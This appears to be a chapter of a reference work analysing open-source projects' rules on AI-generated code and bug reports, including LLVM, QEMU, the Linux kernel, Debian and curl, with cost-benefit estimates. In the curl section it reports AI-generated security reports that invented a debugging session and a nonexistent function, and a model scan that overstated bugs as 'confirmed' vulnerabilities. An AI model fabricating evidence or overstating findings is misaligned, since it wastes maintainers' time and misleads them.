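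In *Zig's Anti-AI Contribution Policy*, Tsai quotes Cro's argument about training new contributors. Cro calls this "contributor poker" because a project that helps newcomers with imperfect patches is betting that some of them will become trusted colleagues. If a model wrote the patch, the newcomer may learn little from the review, even if the code is perfect. Of the practical arguments, this is the only one that doesn't weaken as models improve. But it applies mainly to newcomers, so it gives little reason to stop an experienced Zig developer from using an LLM.

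Gentoo's ethical objections include energy use, the treatment of IT workers, and spam and fraud. Testing the code can't resolve these objections, which apply even if none of the model's output reaches the project. Zig forbids people to look for bugs with an LLM, a rule that copyright can't explain but an ethical objection could.

Gentoo would not make an exception even for a model trained only on suitably licensed code, because the objections about quality and ethics would remain.

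### Undisclosed use

A ban is easy to apply when contributors admit to using AI. The maintainer can close the pull request without reading the patch or judging whether it is good. If the ban is based on copyright or ethics, it doesn't matter how many such patches work.

If contributors don't disclose whether they used AI, maintainers have to guess who wrote the code instead of judging whether it is good. Guessing may be harder than on Wikipedia, because a correct three-line fix can look the same whether a person or an AI wrote it. The original QEMU proposal acknowledged this limitation by saying the project would decline to "(knowingly)" accept AI-generated code. None of the four projects appears to have published figures on compliance, so nobody knows how much undisclosed AI code they contain.

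Petridis (2026), in *The GNOME LLM Policy That I Want*, argues that such policies exist to shape social norms. On this view, a ban can be useful even if the project can't detect AI-generated code, as long as most contributors want to respect the project's wishes. The Developer Certificate of Origin also relies on honesty, because a maintainer usually can't tell whether someone copied a patch from an employer's private code.

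Contributors who honestly follow a ban on AI-generated code may also be the more careful ones, in which case the ban can lower the average quality of the AI-assisted patches that still arrive. Suppose a project receives 100 AI-assisted patches (the numbers are invented). Careful contributors send 50, of which 40 are good, and careless ones send 50, of which 10 are good. A ban then stops nine in ten of the careful contributors' patches and four in ten of the careless ones'. It keeps out 25 bad patches and 40 good ones. The other 35 still arrive, now without any disclosure of AI use, and only 29% of them are good, down from 50%. The ban may still be worthwhile if bad patches do enough damage, and the project loses less if the careful contributors write their fixes by hand.

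Some people break the rule because they have never read it. In May 2026, QEMU (2026) circulated a draft file instructing coding agents that they "MUST abide" by the AI policy. This could stop an agent that follows the file if its user didn't know about the ban, but not if the user told it to ignore the file.

### Correct fixes that the bans turn away

As models get better, a ban on AI-generated code excludes more useful contributions. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) estimates that about 80% of pull requests to SwiftTerm, a terminal emulator library, now involve AI. Early AI fixes patched over symptoms, but over the past year they have started to land "in the right ballpark". This is one maintainer's impression of one project, and a fix in the right ballpark may still need work. Even so, a ban on AI-assisted work would exclude most of the pull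 requests SwiftTerm receives.

Zig has the clearest candidate for a lost contribution. Willison (2026) describes how Bun, a JavaScript runtime that Anthropic owns, made its own compilation four times faster by changing its copy of the Zig compiler. Bun, which uses AI heavily, kept the change in its own version. A change that suits one user can be wrong for the language as a whole, so Zig may not have lost anything it wanted, and the ban means its team doesn't have to assess the change.

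QEMU's ban covered AI-generated patches but not bug reports. Reports surged from about March 2026, according to Bennée's *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age* (2026), and one account filed 120 seemingly valid ones within minutes. One report ran to nearly 4,000 words, and an expert would still have to read it to decide whether the bug mattered. Bennée asked people who find bugs automatically to propose a fix as well, since a patch often makes the problem clearer than pages of description. But when Bennée wrote this in September, QEMU still refused AI-generated patches, so someone whose model had found a bug and written a correct ten-line fix could submit the long report but not the fix.

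### Bans that loosened or tightened

QEMU's developers had expected to relax the ban eventually, and QEMU's *docs*, an earlier draft of the ban, recommended starting with a strict rule and loosening it later. By May 2026, Bonzini thought that better tools had made an absolute ban harder to justify, and that the legal risk looked smaller because projects that accepted AI-assisted code had not had serious legal trouble. The proposal therefore allowed AI where copied code would be easy to remove: tests, documentation, mechanical changes and bug fixes of up to 20 lines.

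Whether a patch is worth accepting depends heavily on how easily its code can be removed. Suppose a good patch is worth four hours of work, and cutting copied code out of a core component years later would take 800. A 1-in-200 chance of copying would cancel the patch's value. If the patch only adds a test that someone can delete in an hour, it would still be worth accepting with a one-in-two chance of copying, leaving aside any legal costs.

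Maydell objected to AI-generated documentation on quality grounds. Code at least has to compile and pass tests, but only human readers can catch a mistake in a manual.

QEMU introduced new rules in December. According to OpenNET's *Проект QEMU разрешил приём изменений, созданных при помощи AI* (2026), the project now accepts AI-generated code if contributors take responsibility for it and label the AI-made parts "AI-used-for:". They must write their own messages to maintainers, though AI may correct the grammar. QEMU doesn't yet accept large AI-generated changes because its developers haven't agreed on them. The labels depend on contributors' honesty as much as the ban did, but a contributor with a small, correct fix no longer has a reason to hide how it was made.

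Other projects have become stricter. Zig's rule covered issues, pull requests and comments in April 2026, and by July it also covered brainstorming, spelling corrections and bug-finding. Also in July, members of Codeberg, the site that hosts Zig's code, voted 358 to 144 to ban AI-coded projects (Holwerda, 2026, *Codeberg’s programmer user base overwhelmingly votes to ban slopcoded projects*). The Linux kernel's staging area, where many newcomers send their first patches, now rejects AI-generated patches unless they are valid security fixes (Wallen, *The Linux Kernel Dev Staging Area Now Rejects AI-Generated Patches*). That exception makes sense if rejecting a valid security fix does far more harm than rejecting a minor cleanup.

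Libreboot, which makes free software for starting up computers, dropped its total ban on AI-generated code after about a month. Its developers still oppose AI, but they build on the Linux kernel, Coreboot and EDK2, all of which accept AI-generated code. OpenNET's *Проект Libreboot отменил полный запрет на код, созданный при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Libreboot would have to maintain its own versions of Coreboot and EDK2 to keep such code out, and doesn't have the resources. Since November it has accepted AI-assisted work from trusted professionals who understand every line and take responsibility for it. Gentoo has the same problem on a larger scale, because a Linux distribution consists mostly of other people's software, such as the kernel, which Gentoo's ban doesn't cover.

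## LLVM, Fedora and the Linux kernel: accepting AI-assisted code if a person answers for it

Libreboot's new condition, that someone must understand AI-assisted code and take responsibility for it, is the most common kind of AI rule that researchers have found in open-source software. LLVM, a collection of compilers and related tools, has one of the most complete versions. According to LLVM's *[docs] Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*, nuisance contributions made with LLMs increased over 2025. The project had always received some nuisance contributions, but had managed until then without a formal rule against them.

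### LLVM's conditions

LLVM lets contributors use any tool, but they must read and review whatever an LLM has written before asking anyone else to. The contributor counts as the author, takes full responsibility and must be able to answer questions about the change. The same conditions apply to design proposals, bug reports and comments. An AI agent may not open a pull request or post a review without a person's approval.

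Contributors must also label work that contains "substantial amounts" of AI-generated content, for instance with an "Assisted-by" line in the message that accompanies a change. The label is meant to help reviewers, and LLVM doesn't try to track which parts of its code are AI-generated. If a court later ruled that a model's output infringed copyright, the labels would not reliably show which code the project should remove.

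LLVM bars everyone, including experienced contributors, from using AI to fix issues marked "good first issue". These tasks are seldom urgent, and LLVM keeps them so that newcomers can get to know the code. The project therefore gains almost nothing from an AI-generated fix. Loris Cro made a similar argument for Zig's total ban, but LLVM applies it only to tasks whose main purpose is teaching.

Maintainers can turn away a contribution without finding an error in it. Under LLVM's "golden rule", the benefit of a change has to exceed the effort that reviewers put into it. This is nearly the break-even condition from the start of this reference, where checking is better than refusing if *pV* exceeds *c*. A maintainer who thinks a pull request breaks the policy pastes in a standard reply asking for more justification. The contributor can then make the change smaller or more useful. If that doesn't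 happen, moderators may lock the conversation.

The contributor therefore bears the burden of proof before review has properly begun. The standard of proof is whatever the maintainer finds persuasive, and LLVM admits that the factors are "impossible to weigh objectively". A correct patch can fail this test if it is long and few people need it.

### The argument over a ban

Reid, the LLVM developer who drafted the policy, first proposed a looser text in *[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy*. It advised newcomers to keep their first changes below 150 lines of new code, excluding tests. Reid called that figure "completely arbitrary". Another developer pointed out that a company's new employee might send a much longer patch that colleagues had already reviewed several times. The final policy just tells newcomers to start small.

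One participant in the same discussion wanted a blanket ban, partly because AI contributions were already using up reviewers' time. Like QEMU's developers, the participant also worried that nobody can tell whether a model has copied incompatibly licensed code, and added that decades of experience suggest people copy such code much less easily.

The final policy makes contributors responsible for the rights in their code but gives them no way to find out what a model copied. Another participant thought the risk was overstated because contributors already bear that responsibility and LLM developers say models no longer reproduce copyrighted material word for word.

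The ban's supporter also worried that rejecting a patch as AI slop amounts to an accusation, which some maintainers would be less willing to make than others. A ban would not avoid this, because enforcing it against a contributor who hasn't admitted to using AI means accusing them of hiding it, a more serious charge than wasting a reviewer's time.

In the participant's last example, a company pays an employee to add a feature. The employee submits a poor AI-generated patch, two maintainers decline to spend time on it, and the only reviewer left is a coworker whose managers require AI use. The coworker approves the patch, and it is ready to merge. This is a gap in LLVM's rule, but it comes from letting colleagues approve each other's work, so requiring an independent reviewer would close it for human-written patches too.

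Developers also disagreed about who had to justify the policy itself. In the second *[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy* thread, one wrote that "the burden of proof is on the proponents of such restrictions", because LLVM had allowed everything it didn't specifically forbid. Another developer replied that LLVM had long discouraged bulk automated changes, even those made with a simple script, unless the community approved them first. If AI-generated changes count as bulk automated changes, the people who want to submit them have to make the case. Both sides accepted that the existing default should decide who had the burden, but disagreed about what that default was.

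Alex, writing for LLVM's project council, reported broad support and accepted the policy. One developer had asked for a set procedure to exempt narrow maintenance tools, and others preferred to wait until someone needed one. LLVM has since exempted one bot, which uses an LLM to help maintain some of the project's build files.

### Disclosure at Fedora, Linux and Debian

LLVM's first draft took much of its wording from a 2025 proposal at Fedora, a Linux distribution. The draft required contributors to treat AI output as a suggestion and to review, test and understand everything they submitted, but only encouraged them to mention significant AI use. In the second *[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy* thread, Reid explained that most of Fedora's text was removed because "owning the contribution" was too vague. A reviewer can more easily check whether a contributor has answered a question.

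The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, began with a firmer disclosure rule and is now dropping it. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), senior maintainers agreed at their 2025 summit that a person must be accountable for every patch, that purely machine-generated submissions are unwelcome, and that contributors should disclose the tools they use. Sasha Levin offered to write this down but did not commit to enforcing it.

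Contributors were supposed to add an "Assisted-by" tag that named the AI agent and the model version. In March 2026, Van Assche (2026) reported on the kernel's mailing list that the project's patch-checking script flagged the tag. In July, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* shortened it to "Assisted-by: LLM", because naming models gave their makers free advertising. Another developer wanted to know how much the LLM had done. The suggested tags, which Brauner quoted in a reply, ranged from "translate commit message" to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does".

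By October, Levin was proposing to remove the tag. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10% of the 18,533 changes in the test releases of Linux 7.3 carried it, although developers believed AI use was far more common. Many contributors didn't know about the requirement, and others ignored it. A developer in the July mailing-list thread had explained that maintainers couldn't enforce it because a contributor who leaves out the tag can deny using AI, and even obvious signs of AI use aren't proof.

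If AI had helped with, say, 40% of those changes, then three-quarters of the AI-assisted changes would have been untagged, and a third of all untagged changes would have been AI-assisted. A reviewer who took a missing tag as evidence that a human wrote the change without AI would often be wrong.

At their October 2026 summit, the maintainers agreed to drop the tag. They still want contributors to explain how they made a patch, but in the cover letter, which doesn't become part of the permanent record, according to a passage from the news site LWN quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026). Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers, already required disclosure but forbade tags that credit an LLM, according to a message on the kernel list.

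Laurent Pinchart, a kernel developer, objected that the project needs clear expectations even if some people ignore them. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, replied that the project would not make "stupid rules" against using tools and that developers should understand what they are doing. Contributors must still take full responsibility for their patches and sign the certificate of origin. Levin's change had support from several prominent maintainers but had not gone into the kernel by mid-October.

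LPAR argues that without tags, nobody could enforce the kernel's license in the United States. US copyright doesn't protect purely AI-generated material, and an applicant for registration has to identify the human-written parts. LPAR's claim is too strong, because much of the kernel is older than LLMs, and a tag on a whole patch never showed which lines a model wrote. But the tags could have helped someone looking for AI-related defects or copied code, and a cover letter will be harder to find years later.

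Debian, another Linux distribution, put the question to its developers in August 2026. The eight proposals in Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) ranged from a ban in the Social Contract, Debian's statement of principles, to acceptance without special rules. The winning text neither endorses nor prohibits AI. Contributors must understand, review and test AI output, and the project encourages but doesn't require them to disclose it. They may not give confidential material, such as unpublished security bugs, to outside AI services without permission. Anyone planning automated changes to many packages should discuss them first.

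Debian (2026) counted 425 votes. The ban needed three times as many voters to prefer it to "none of the above" as preferred "none of the above" to it, but 144 preferred the ban and 257 preferred "none of the above". The winning text beat its closest rival by 203 to 148. That rival would have allowed AI-assisted work on several conditions, including that contributors "should disclose" significant AI use. The two texts differed in other ways too, so the result doesn't reflect voters' views on disclosure alone.

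| Project | What the contributor must do | Disclosure of AI use | Work without a person in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLVM | Read and review the work, and answer questions about it | Required if substantial | Banned, with one exception |
| Fedora (2025 proposal) | Review, test and understand the work | Encouraged if significant | AI may help with a review but not decide it |
| Linux kernel | Take full responsibility and certify the code's origin | Tag being dropped; maintainers want a note in the cover letter | Unwelcome |
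| Debian | Understand, review and test the work | Encouraged | Bulk changes need prior discussion and human oversight |

*How four projects accept AI-assisted contributions.*

A Debian reviewer therefore still has to judge the change on its merits. *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 300 code repositories by the security company OX Security. The analysis found that AI-written code was no worse per line than human code, but there was much more of it. If that is typical, Debian is right to apply one standard to all code, but its reviewers may not have time to apply it properly.

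### Node.js: a known author and 19,000 lines

Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside web browsers, received a pull request of about 19,000 lines in early 2026 from Matteo Collina, a member of its technical steering committee. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had generated the code, which added a virtual file system. More than 80 developers then signed a petition to ban AI-assisted contributions from the project, according to *To Ban or not to Ban?*.

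The usual worries about strangers didn't apply, because the project knew Collina, who would presumably be there to answer questions and fix bugs. But other people still had to read the code, which was about 127 times as long as the limit for newcomers in LLVM's first draft.

Suppose a reviewer can properly check 200 lines an hour, so that the whole change takes 95 hours whoever wrote it, and that Collina's record raises *p*, the probability that the change is good, to 90%. Under the earlier formula, checking is better than refusing only if the feature is worth more than about 106 hours of work. Checking is better than trusting the author only if a bad change would do more than 950 hours of harm, which it easily could because many companies run Node.js on their servers.

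A ban on AI would have solved this problem, and so would a limit on the size of pull requests. The limit would also have applied to 19,000 handwritten lines, which would take just as long to read. But some features don't divide neatly into small pieces, and splitting a change doesn't reduce the total amount of code.

Review by others is still useful when the author is an expert. According to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026), Torvalds posted a kernel change in October 2026 that Claude Code had written under his direction. He had run the benchmarks himself. Reviewers then found a race condition, a bug that depends on the timing of events, and Torvalds handed further development to a colleague who had worked on the same problem. The case shows that an expert can direct the work, test it and take responsibility for it, yet still miss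 a serious error. The bug isn't evidence against the tool, because experts make such mistakes without AI too.

### How many projects ban, permit or set conditions

*To Ban or not to Ban?* examined the public rules of 67 open-source projects as they stood in February 2026. Two researchers sorted each project by its main approach:

- 40 projects (60%) accepted AI-assisted work under AI-specific conditions, such as disclosure or human accountability.
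- 14 (21%) mainly prohibited it.
- 13 (19%) relied on their ordinary quality rules, whatever tools the contributor had used.

About 79% therefore had no general ban, close to the 78% of policies that permitted AI-assisted work in the earlier research cited by *Who Pays the Review Cost?*. But 43% of the projects with conditions also refused some kinds of AI contribution outright, such as fully generated pull requests. Including the projects that mainly prohibited AI, about 30 of the 67 refused at least some kinds of AI contribution.

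CloudNativePG, a project for running databases on Kubernetes, is typical of those that accept AI-assisted code with conditions. Its aim was to shift "the burden of proof back to the contributor", and it doesn't accept "The AI generated it" as an answer to a reviewer's question.

These percentages cover only projects with written AI rules, which most projects don't have. The researchers started with the 800 most popular repositories on GitHub, some of which weren't software, and found explicit rules in 37. They found the other 30 projects by following links from those, which favors projects that take part in the debate. RedMonk's survey of 70 policies also leaves out projects without one. Maintainers of projects with no AI rule decide case by case, and there are no good figures on what they do.

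The count is also going out of date quickly. QEMU, one of the 14 projects that banned AI-assisted contributions, now allows them under certain conditions, and the kernel project is dropping its tag less than a year after introducing it.

### Can anyone check that a contributor understands?

Like Wikipedia's editors, code reviewers used to take polished work as a sign that the contributor understood it. In *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*, Nelson (2026) lists the loss of this signal as one of three reasons for new rules at the Rust programming language project. A signed statement is a weak replacement because a contributor can sign one without reading the code.

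Questions during review are a better test, but a participant in LLVM's second thread pointed out that a contributor can paste each question into an LLM and post its answer. The reviewer then spends more time than if the contributor had admitted to not knowing. Current models explain code well, so a good written answer may be weak evidence that the contributor understands the code.

Rust's *Writing LLM-created code* applies its test earlier, before a contributor writes any code with an LLM. The contributor must first find a reviewer who volunteers to look at the code, and describe their own experience and the problem they want to solve. They must also write the pull request's description and all comments themselves. They could still have an LLM write these, but the reviewer has at least agreed to the work and can withdraw before there are thousands of lines to read. A newcomer with a good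 fix may be unable to submit it if no one volunteers.

Some contributors will sincerely believe that they understand code when they don't, and a penalty for dishonesty would not catch them. One LLVM developer admitted to using AI out of laziness, for unfamiliar tasks or for large rewrites, and to being less able to review the result in each case.

For some changes, the project can test the code instead of the person. LLVM's policy gives the example of a pull request with a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks whether a compiler optimization preserves a program's meaning. The proof is just as good if the contributor couldn't have explained it. But it covers only the property the tool checks, and someone still has to decide whether the project wants the change and who will maintain it.

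### Whether disclosure hurts a contributor's chances

Contributors have reason to fear that disclosing AI use will count against them. One LLVM developer wrote that a pull request description with the usual marks of AI writing was enough to reject the change without looking at the code. Parts of some projects, including the Linux kernel's staging area, also treat admitted AI use as grounds for refusal. A contributor who expects this loses nothing by not disclosing it, unless a maintainer can prove the omission.

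Nobody seems to have measured the effect well. *To Ban or not to Ban?* leaves to future research how often people disclose AI use and whether maintainers then treat their work unfairly. To test the second question, researchers could give reviewers identical patches with and without the label. Comparing the acceptance rates of existing labeled and unlabeled patches wouldn't settle it, because people who follow disclosure rules are probably more careful in other ways. Their patches could be better than average and still be accepted only at the average rate, which would hide a penalty.

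Disclosure can also help the contributor if reviewers use it to decide where to look. A contributor who writes that an LLM produced the tests but not the main function saves the reviewer some guesswork. The kernel's bare "Assisted-by: LLM" tag didn't show which parts the LLM had produced, which is a good reason to prefer a sentence in the cover letter.

### Contributors with no reputation to lose

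Accountability depends mainly on the consequences a contributor faces later. If a regular LLVM contributor keeps sending careless patches, colleagues will stop reviewing them, and a company can discipline an employee. A participant in LLVM's second thread contrasted this with "the general public", over whom a project has no such leverage. LLVM can lock a conversation or exclude someone, but a person who only meant to send one patch loses very little.

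Suppose that checking an AI-generated patch takes a contributor two hours and raises its chance of acceptance from 20% to 60%, and that acceptance is worth three hours' effort to them. The check gains a one-time contributor an average of 1.2 hours, less than the two it takes, so they will skip it. If a rejection also loses a regular contributor three hours' worth of goodwill, the check gains them 2.4 hours, so they will do it. The same rule can therefore lead regular contributors to work more carefully than one-time contributors, even when neither is dishonest.

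Some LLVM developers therefore wanted to discourage newcomers from generating code with AI, while trusting established contributors to use it. This approach targets the people whom accountability affects least, but it also turns away good work. One participant, a computer enthusiast but not a compiler engineer, had reported quite a few bugs over the years, and several of those reports led to fixes in LLVM or the Linux kernel. Such people may have no reputation in the project and no wish to build one. Alternatively, an established member could vouch for a newcomer, so that someone with a reputation to lose has a reason to look at the work first.

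## curl, tldraw and Ghostty: what projects do when checking costs too much

curl, a tool and code library for transferring data, has perhaps thirty billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Most reports of security flaws in it come from people who have never submitted anything to the project before, according to Stenberg, who founded curl and still leads it. Many use pseudonyms. These people usually have no reputation in the project to lose, and the maintainers have nobody to vouch for them. The maintainers investigate their reports anyway because any of them may describe a real flaw.

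### What a report costs

curl received 181 security reports in 2025, up from 86 in 2024, as Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] January 2, 2026*, told the project's followers. Far fewer of them were right. Of the 477 reports that arrived between 2019 and October 2024, the team had confirmed 73, or about 15%, according to Stenberg (2024), in *curl bug-bounty stats*. In 2025 the share fell to about 5%.

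*Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) gives one of the few public estimates of how much time a software project spends checking reports. curl's security team has seven members, and three or four of them spend between 30 minutes and three hours each on every report. Each report therefore takes between 1.5 and 12 hours of work, and eight reports arrived in one week in July 2025. Stenberg works on curl full time, but some of the others have only about three hours a week for it, so one bad report can use up all of that time.

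These figures are a maintainer's estimates. If a typical report takes three people an hour each, the 181 reports in 2025 took about 540 hours. The team spends 20 hours on checking for every real vulnerability it finds if 15% of reports identify one, and 60 hours if only 5% do.

Only about a fifth of the reports in the first half of 2025 were obviously AI-generated. Stenberg suspected AI in many others but couldn't tell. By February 2026 he estimated that 30% to 70% of reports were AI junk, though he admitted that the exact rate is hard to assess.

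Asking for evidence did not reliably shorten the checks. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes a May 2025 report of a supposed flaw in how curl handles HTTP/3, a newer version of the web's transfer protocol. The report included a proof of concept and output from a debugging session, but the session was invented and the supposedly faulty function did not exist. Stenberg admitted to wasting "far too much time" on the report.

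### Why curl stopped paying for reports

curl had paid for confirmed vulnerabilities since 2019, with rewards that ran from $500 for a minor flaw up to $10,000 for a critical one. The program led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and cost sponsors just over $100,000. It ended on 31 January 2026. Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, blames AI slop, a decline in reports that people had apparently written themselves, and reporters who argued at length that their finding was critical but wouldn't help fix it. Without the money, the hope was, people would have less reason to send in whatever a chatbot told them.

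The project had already tried gentler measures. A form asked reporters to declare AI use, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting to it. Banned reporters could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat. Stenberg also considered a refundable entry fee, but rejected it because international payments and refunds are a lot of work and the fee would put off some people with real findings.

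The evidence that bounty payments caused the surge in reports is mixed. HackerOne, the platform that handled curl's reports, compared the program with other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails. Their report volumes had stayed flat or fallen slightly while curl's rose sharply, so a bounty alone can't explain the rise. At Stenberg's talk in February, an audience member said reports to a project with no bounty had increased by 600%. A few days later, Stenberg posted that, based on early data, ending the bounty might not make much difference.

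### The reports improve and the work grows

In March 2026 the slop more or less stopped. Stenberg (2026) reports in *High-Quality Chaos* that the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had returned to 15% or 16%, and that many more of the rest identified ordinary bugs. Almost every report now showed signs of AI use, and reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate.

When asked what curl had done to bring this about, Stenberg, who posts as bagder (2026), answered, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". The change in tooling probably explains most of it. The volume of reports rose after curl stopped offering rewards, and developers from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, git and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they saw the same trend. But the bounty had ended only weeks earlier, which may have driven away some of the worst reporters just as the tools improved.

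| Year | Reports | Share confirmed | Real vulnerabilities | Other reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 86 | 15–16% | about 13 | about 73 |
| 2025 | 181 | about 5% | about 9 | about 172 |
| 2026, at the spring rate | about 365 | 15–16% | about 57 | about 308 |

*Security reports to curl. The last two columns, and the 2026 total, are calculated from Stenberg's rates.*

The share of good reports tripled between 2025 and spring 2026, but the number of reports that weren't vulnerabilities rose by more than three-quarters, so a project that tracked only the percentage would have wrongly thought its problem was solved.

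A real vulnerability also takes longer to deal with than a false one. *The pressure*, a May post included in Stenberg (2026), *curl up 2026 summary*, describes the steps: verify the claim, judge its severity, write a patch, find out when the bug entered the code and write a public advisory, while corresponding with the reporter. If the work after verification takes ten hours per vulnerability, the yearly total rises from about 630 hours in 2025 to about 1,670 at the 2026 rate, even though the reports are much better. Stenberg already worked about 50 hours a week and was now spending nearly every day on security reports. By mid-June, eighteen confirmed vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release, twice as many as curl had published in all of 2025.

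Other software has the same problem. The research group Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 serious vulnerabilities that notable organizations published in June 2026, more than three times the highest monthly count before April 2026.

People still have to check what the tools report, because whether something is a vulnerability depends on what the software is supposed to do. In May, Anthropic's Mythos model scanned curl and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. curl's security team spent several hours checking them and agreed with one. Three of the others described behavior that curl's documentation already warns about, and the fourth was a bug but not a vulnerability. The scan also listed about twenty bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, and hardly any were false. An outside engineer spent a week reviewing curl, apparently with OpenAI's models, and reported 22 issues. The team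 had confirmed one of them as a vulnerability when Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026* described the review.

Stenberg now asks reporters to do more of the work. A good report opens with a short, human-written explanation and includes a script that triggers the flaw, a suggested patch and the earliest affected version. The script is better evidence than the debugging session in the HTTP/3 report because the team can run it. Running it shows that the behavior is real but doesn't show that it matters, and many recent reports combine curl's options in sequences that no real application would use.

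### Why refusing by default is most dangerous here

If a check takes three hours and a report has a 5% chance of being right, the break-even formula favors checking when ignoring a real flaw would do more harm than losing 60 hours of work. An unread encyclopedia draft is seldom worth that much, but a security hole in software that runs on billions of devices can easily do its users more harm than that.

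Most of curl's vulnerabilities are minor, though, so the case for checking everything depends on a few severe ones. At three hours each, the team spent roughly 800 hours on the 267 reports from 2024 and 2025, and in those years it published no vulnerability that it graded HIGH or CRITICAL. On 15 September 2026, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a flaw that an AI-based scanner had found. A malicious server could use it to run its own code on a computer that was uploading a file, although this required a long list of conditions and a crash was more likely. The team confirmed the flaw within hours and shortened its release cycle by two weeks to ship the fix. Under a rule against AI-generated reports, the team would have rejected the most serious report in about three years.

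A wrong refusal is worse in security work than elsewhere because a break-in can't be undone, whereas a declined Wikipedia draft can be resubmitted. Other people can also find the flaw after a report is refused. curl now receives detailed duplicates, so different people are finding the same flaw independently, and some of the people running these tools are presumably attackers. While the bounty lasted, reporters' severity ratings didn't help with sorting, because nearly everyone labeled their report critical.

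Accepting every report into the queue can also lead a team to reject real ones, because time spent on invented flaws leaves less attention for genuine reports. Stenberg's February slides, *Open Source Security in spite of AI* (2026), list such rejections among the effects of overload.

Refusing even a trivial report can take a lot of work. curl can decide which flaws receive an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, but reporters can appeal. In February 2026, one reporter appealed over a bug that required a hostname the internet's naming system doesn't allow. MITRE, the organization that rules on such disputes, asked curl for its reasons, then asked again in May and in June, before agreeing that the bug was not a vulnerability. Granting the entry would have been easier for curl, but every new entry prompts security teams around the world to install an update.

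### A month of refusing everything

curl did eventually adopt a default-reject rule, for one month. It accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026, except through paid support contracts. One person wrote to Stenberg's private address regardless, and Stenberg ignored the email. The rules of the CVE program require a response to some critical flaws within 72 hours, but no such case arose.

Stenberg (2026) judged the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers rested, reviewed pull requests that had been waiting, and worked on neglected code. No company bought a support contract to get its reports read during July. Stenberg concludes that commercial users weren't worried, but they may not have noticed the pause. Stenberg wrote "We don't know yet" in August about whether attackers had gained from it.

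The pause was much safer than a permanent refusal because everyone knew when it would end, so anyone who found a real flaw could wait to report it. But it still risked delaying an urgent report. If Tong had found the September flaw on 1 July, curl's maintainers would have learned of it about a month late.

The high volume of reports continued, and since 26 October curl has sorted them by how much harm the reported flaw could do. Reports of HIGH or CRITICAL flaws stay private. The rest go into the public issue tracker, where anyone can help assess the flaw or write the fix. Over 90% of past submissions could quickly be identified as less serious, so sorting takes little work. Attackers can now read about minor flaws somewhat earlier, which Stenberg accepts because those flaws do limited damage. The policy may spread the work over more people, but it doesn't reduce the work per report.

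curl has not needed anything like this for pull requests. Contributors open more than 200 a month, and about 200 automated jobs test each one before a maintainer has to look at it. Stenberg said in January that AI-generated pull requests had not been a problem for the project.

### tldraw closes outside pull requests

Automated tests help less when a change works but nobody wants it. In January 2026 tldraw, a digital whiteboard with public source code, announced that it would automatically close pull requests from outsiders. Its founder, Steve Ruiz, said some of the AI-generated pull requests were formally correct, but most showed a poor grasp of the code or lacked context, and their authors often didn't respond to follow-up.

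Software closes any pull request opened by an outsider before anyone judges the change. Outsiders can still report bugs and discuss ideas, but they cannot meet the burden of proof with code, however good it is.

Part of the trouble had started inside tldraw. Ruiz had been using an AI tool to expand rough notes into full descriptions of problems to fix, and some of these descriptions were wrong. Outsiders then gave them to their own AI tools, which wrote tidy code for problems that didn't exist. Ruiz concluded more broadly that if a maintainer with an AI tool can write the code in minutes, a stranger's version is worth little, but outsiders can still offer a good account of what is wrong. In terms of the formula, *V* has fallen for pull requests but not for bug reports. The argument is convincing for small fixes but weaker when a contributor knows something the maintainers don't, such as how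 the software behaves on unusual hardware.

### Ghostty asks for an introduction first

Ghostty, a terminal program, judges the contributor first but leaves a way in. Its creator, Mitchell Hashimoto, released a tool called Vouch in February 2026, and Ghostty uses it as follows:

1. A newcomer opens a discussion and explains briefly, in their own words, what they want to change and why.
2. A maintainer who is satisfied replies with a short command.
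3. Software adds the newcomer's username to a public list kept with the project's code.
4. The newcomer can now open pull requests, which maintainers review in the usual way. If someone who isn't on the list opens one, software closes it.

Only maintainers can vouch for contributors at Ghostty, so a newcomer who gets in can't vouch for others. Other projects that adopt the tool can choose differently. Being on the list creates a presumption in the contributor's favor that lasts until a maintainer "denounces" them, which can happen if they repeatedly send poor work or break the rules. The public list then marks them as denounced, and software closes whatever they submit.

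Projects can also import each other's lists. A contributor trusted at one project could then start work at another without asking again, but a mistaken denunciation would spread the same way. Ghostty's public list exposes contributors to the kind of suspicion Zig's rules try to prevent.

Vouching takes little time because a maintainer reads a few sentences before anyone has to read code. As an invented example, suppose a project receives 100 pull requests from newcomers, of which 20 are good and worth four hours each, and reviewing each request takes an hour. Reviewing them all takes 100 hours and gains 80, so the project would be 20 hours better off closing them unread. Suppose it instead asks for introductions, which take five minutes each to read. Fifteen good contributors and 25 others apply, and maintainers admit 12 of the good ones and 10 of the others. The project then spends about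 25 hours and gains 48, though it loses eight good contributions.

This depends on the introduction helping maintainers decide whom to admit. If all 100 people apply with polished chatbot text, and maintainers can do no better than admit half at random, the project loses about 18 hours and would have done better to copy tldraw. Ghostty tells newcomers not to have an AI write the introduction, but it can't easily check whether they comply.

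### What GitHub lets maintainers switch off

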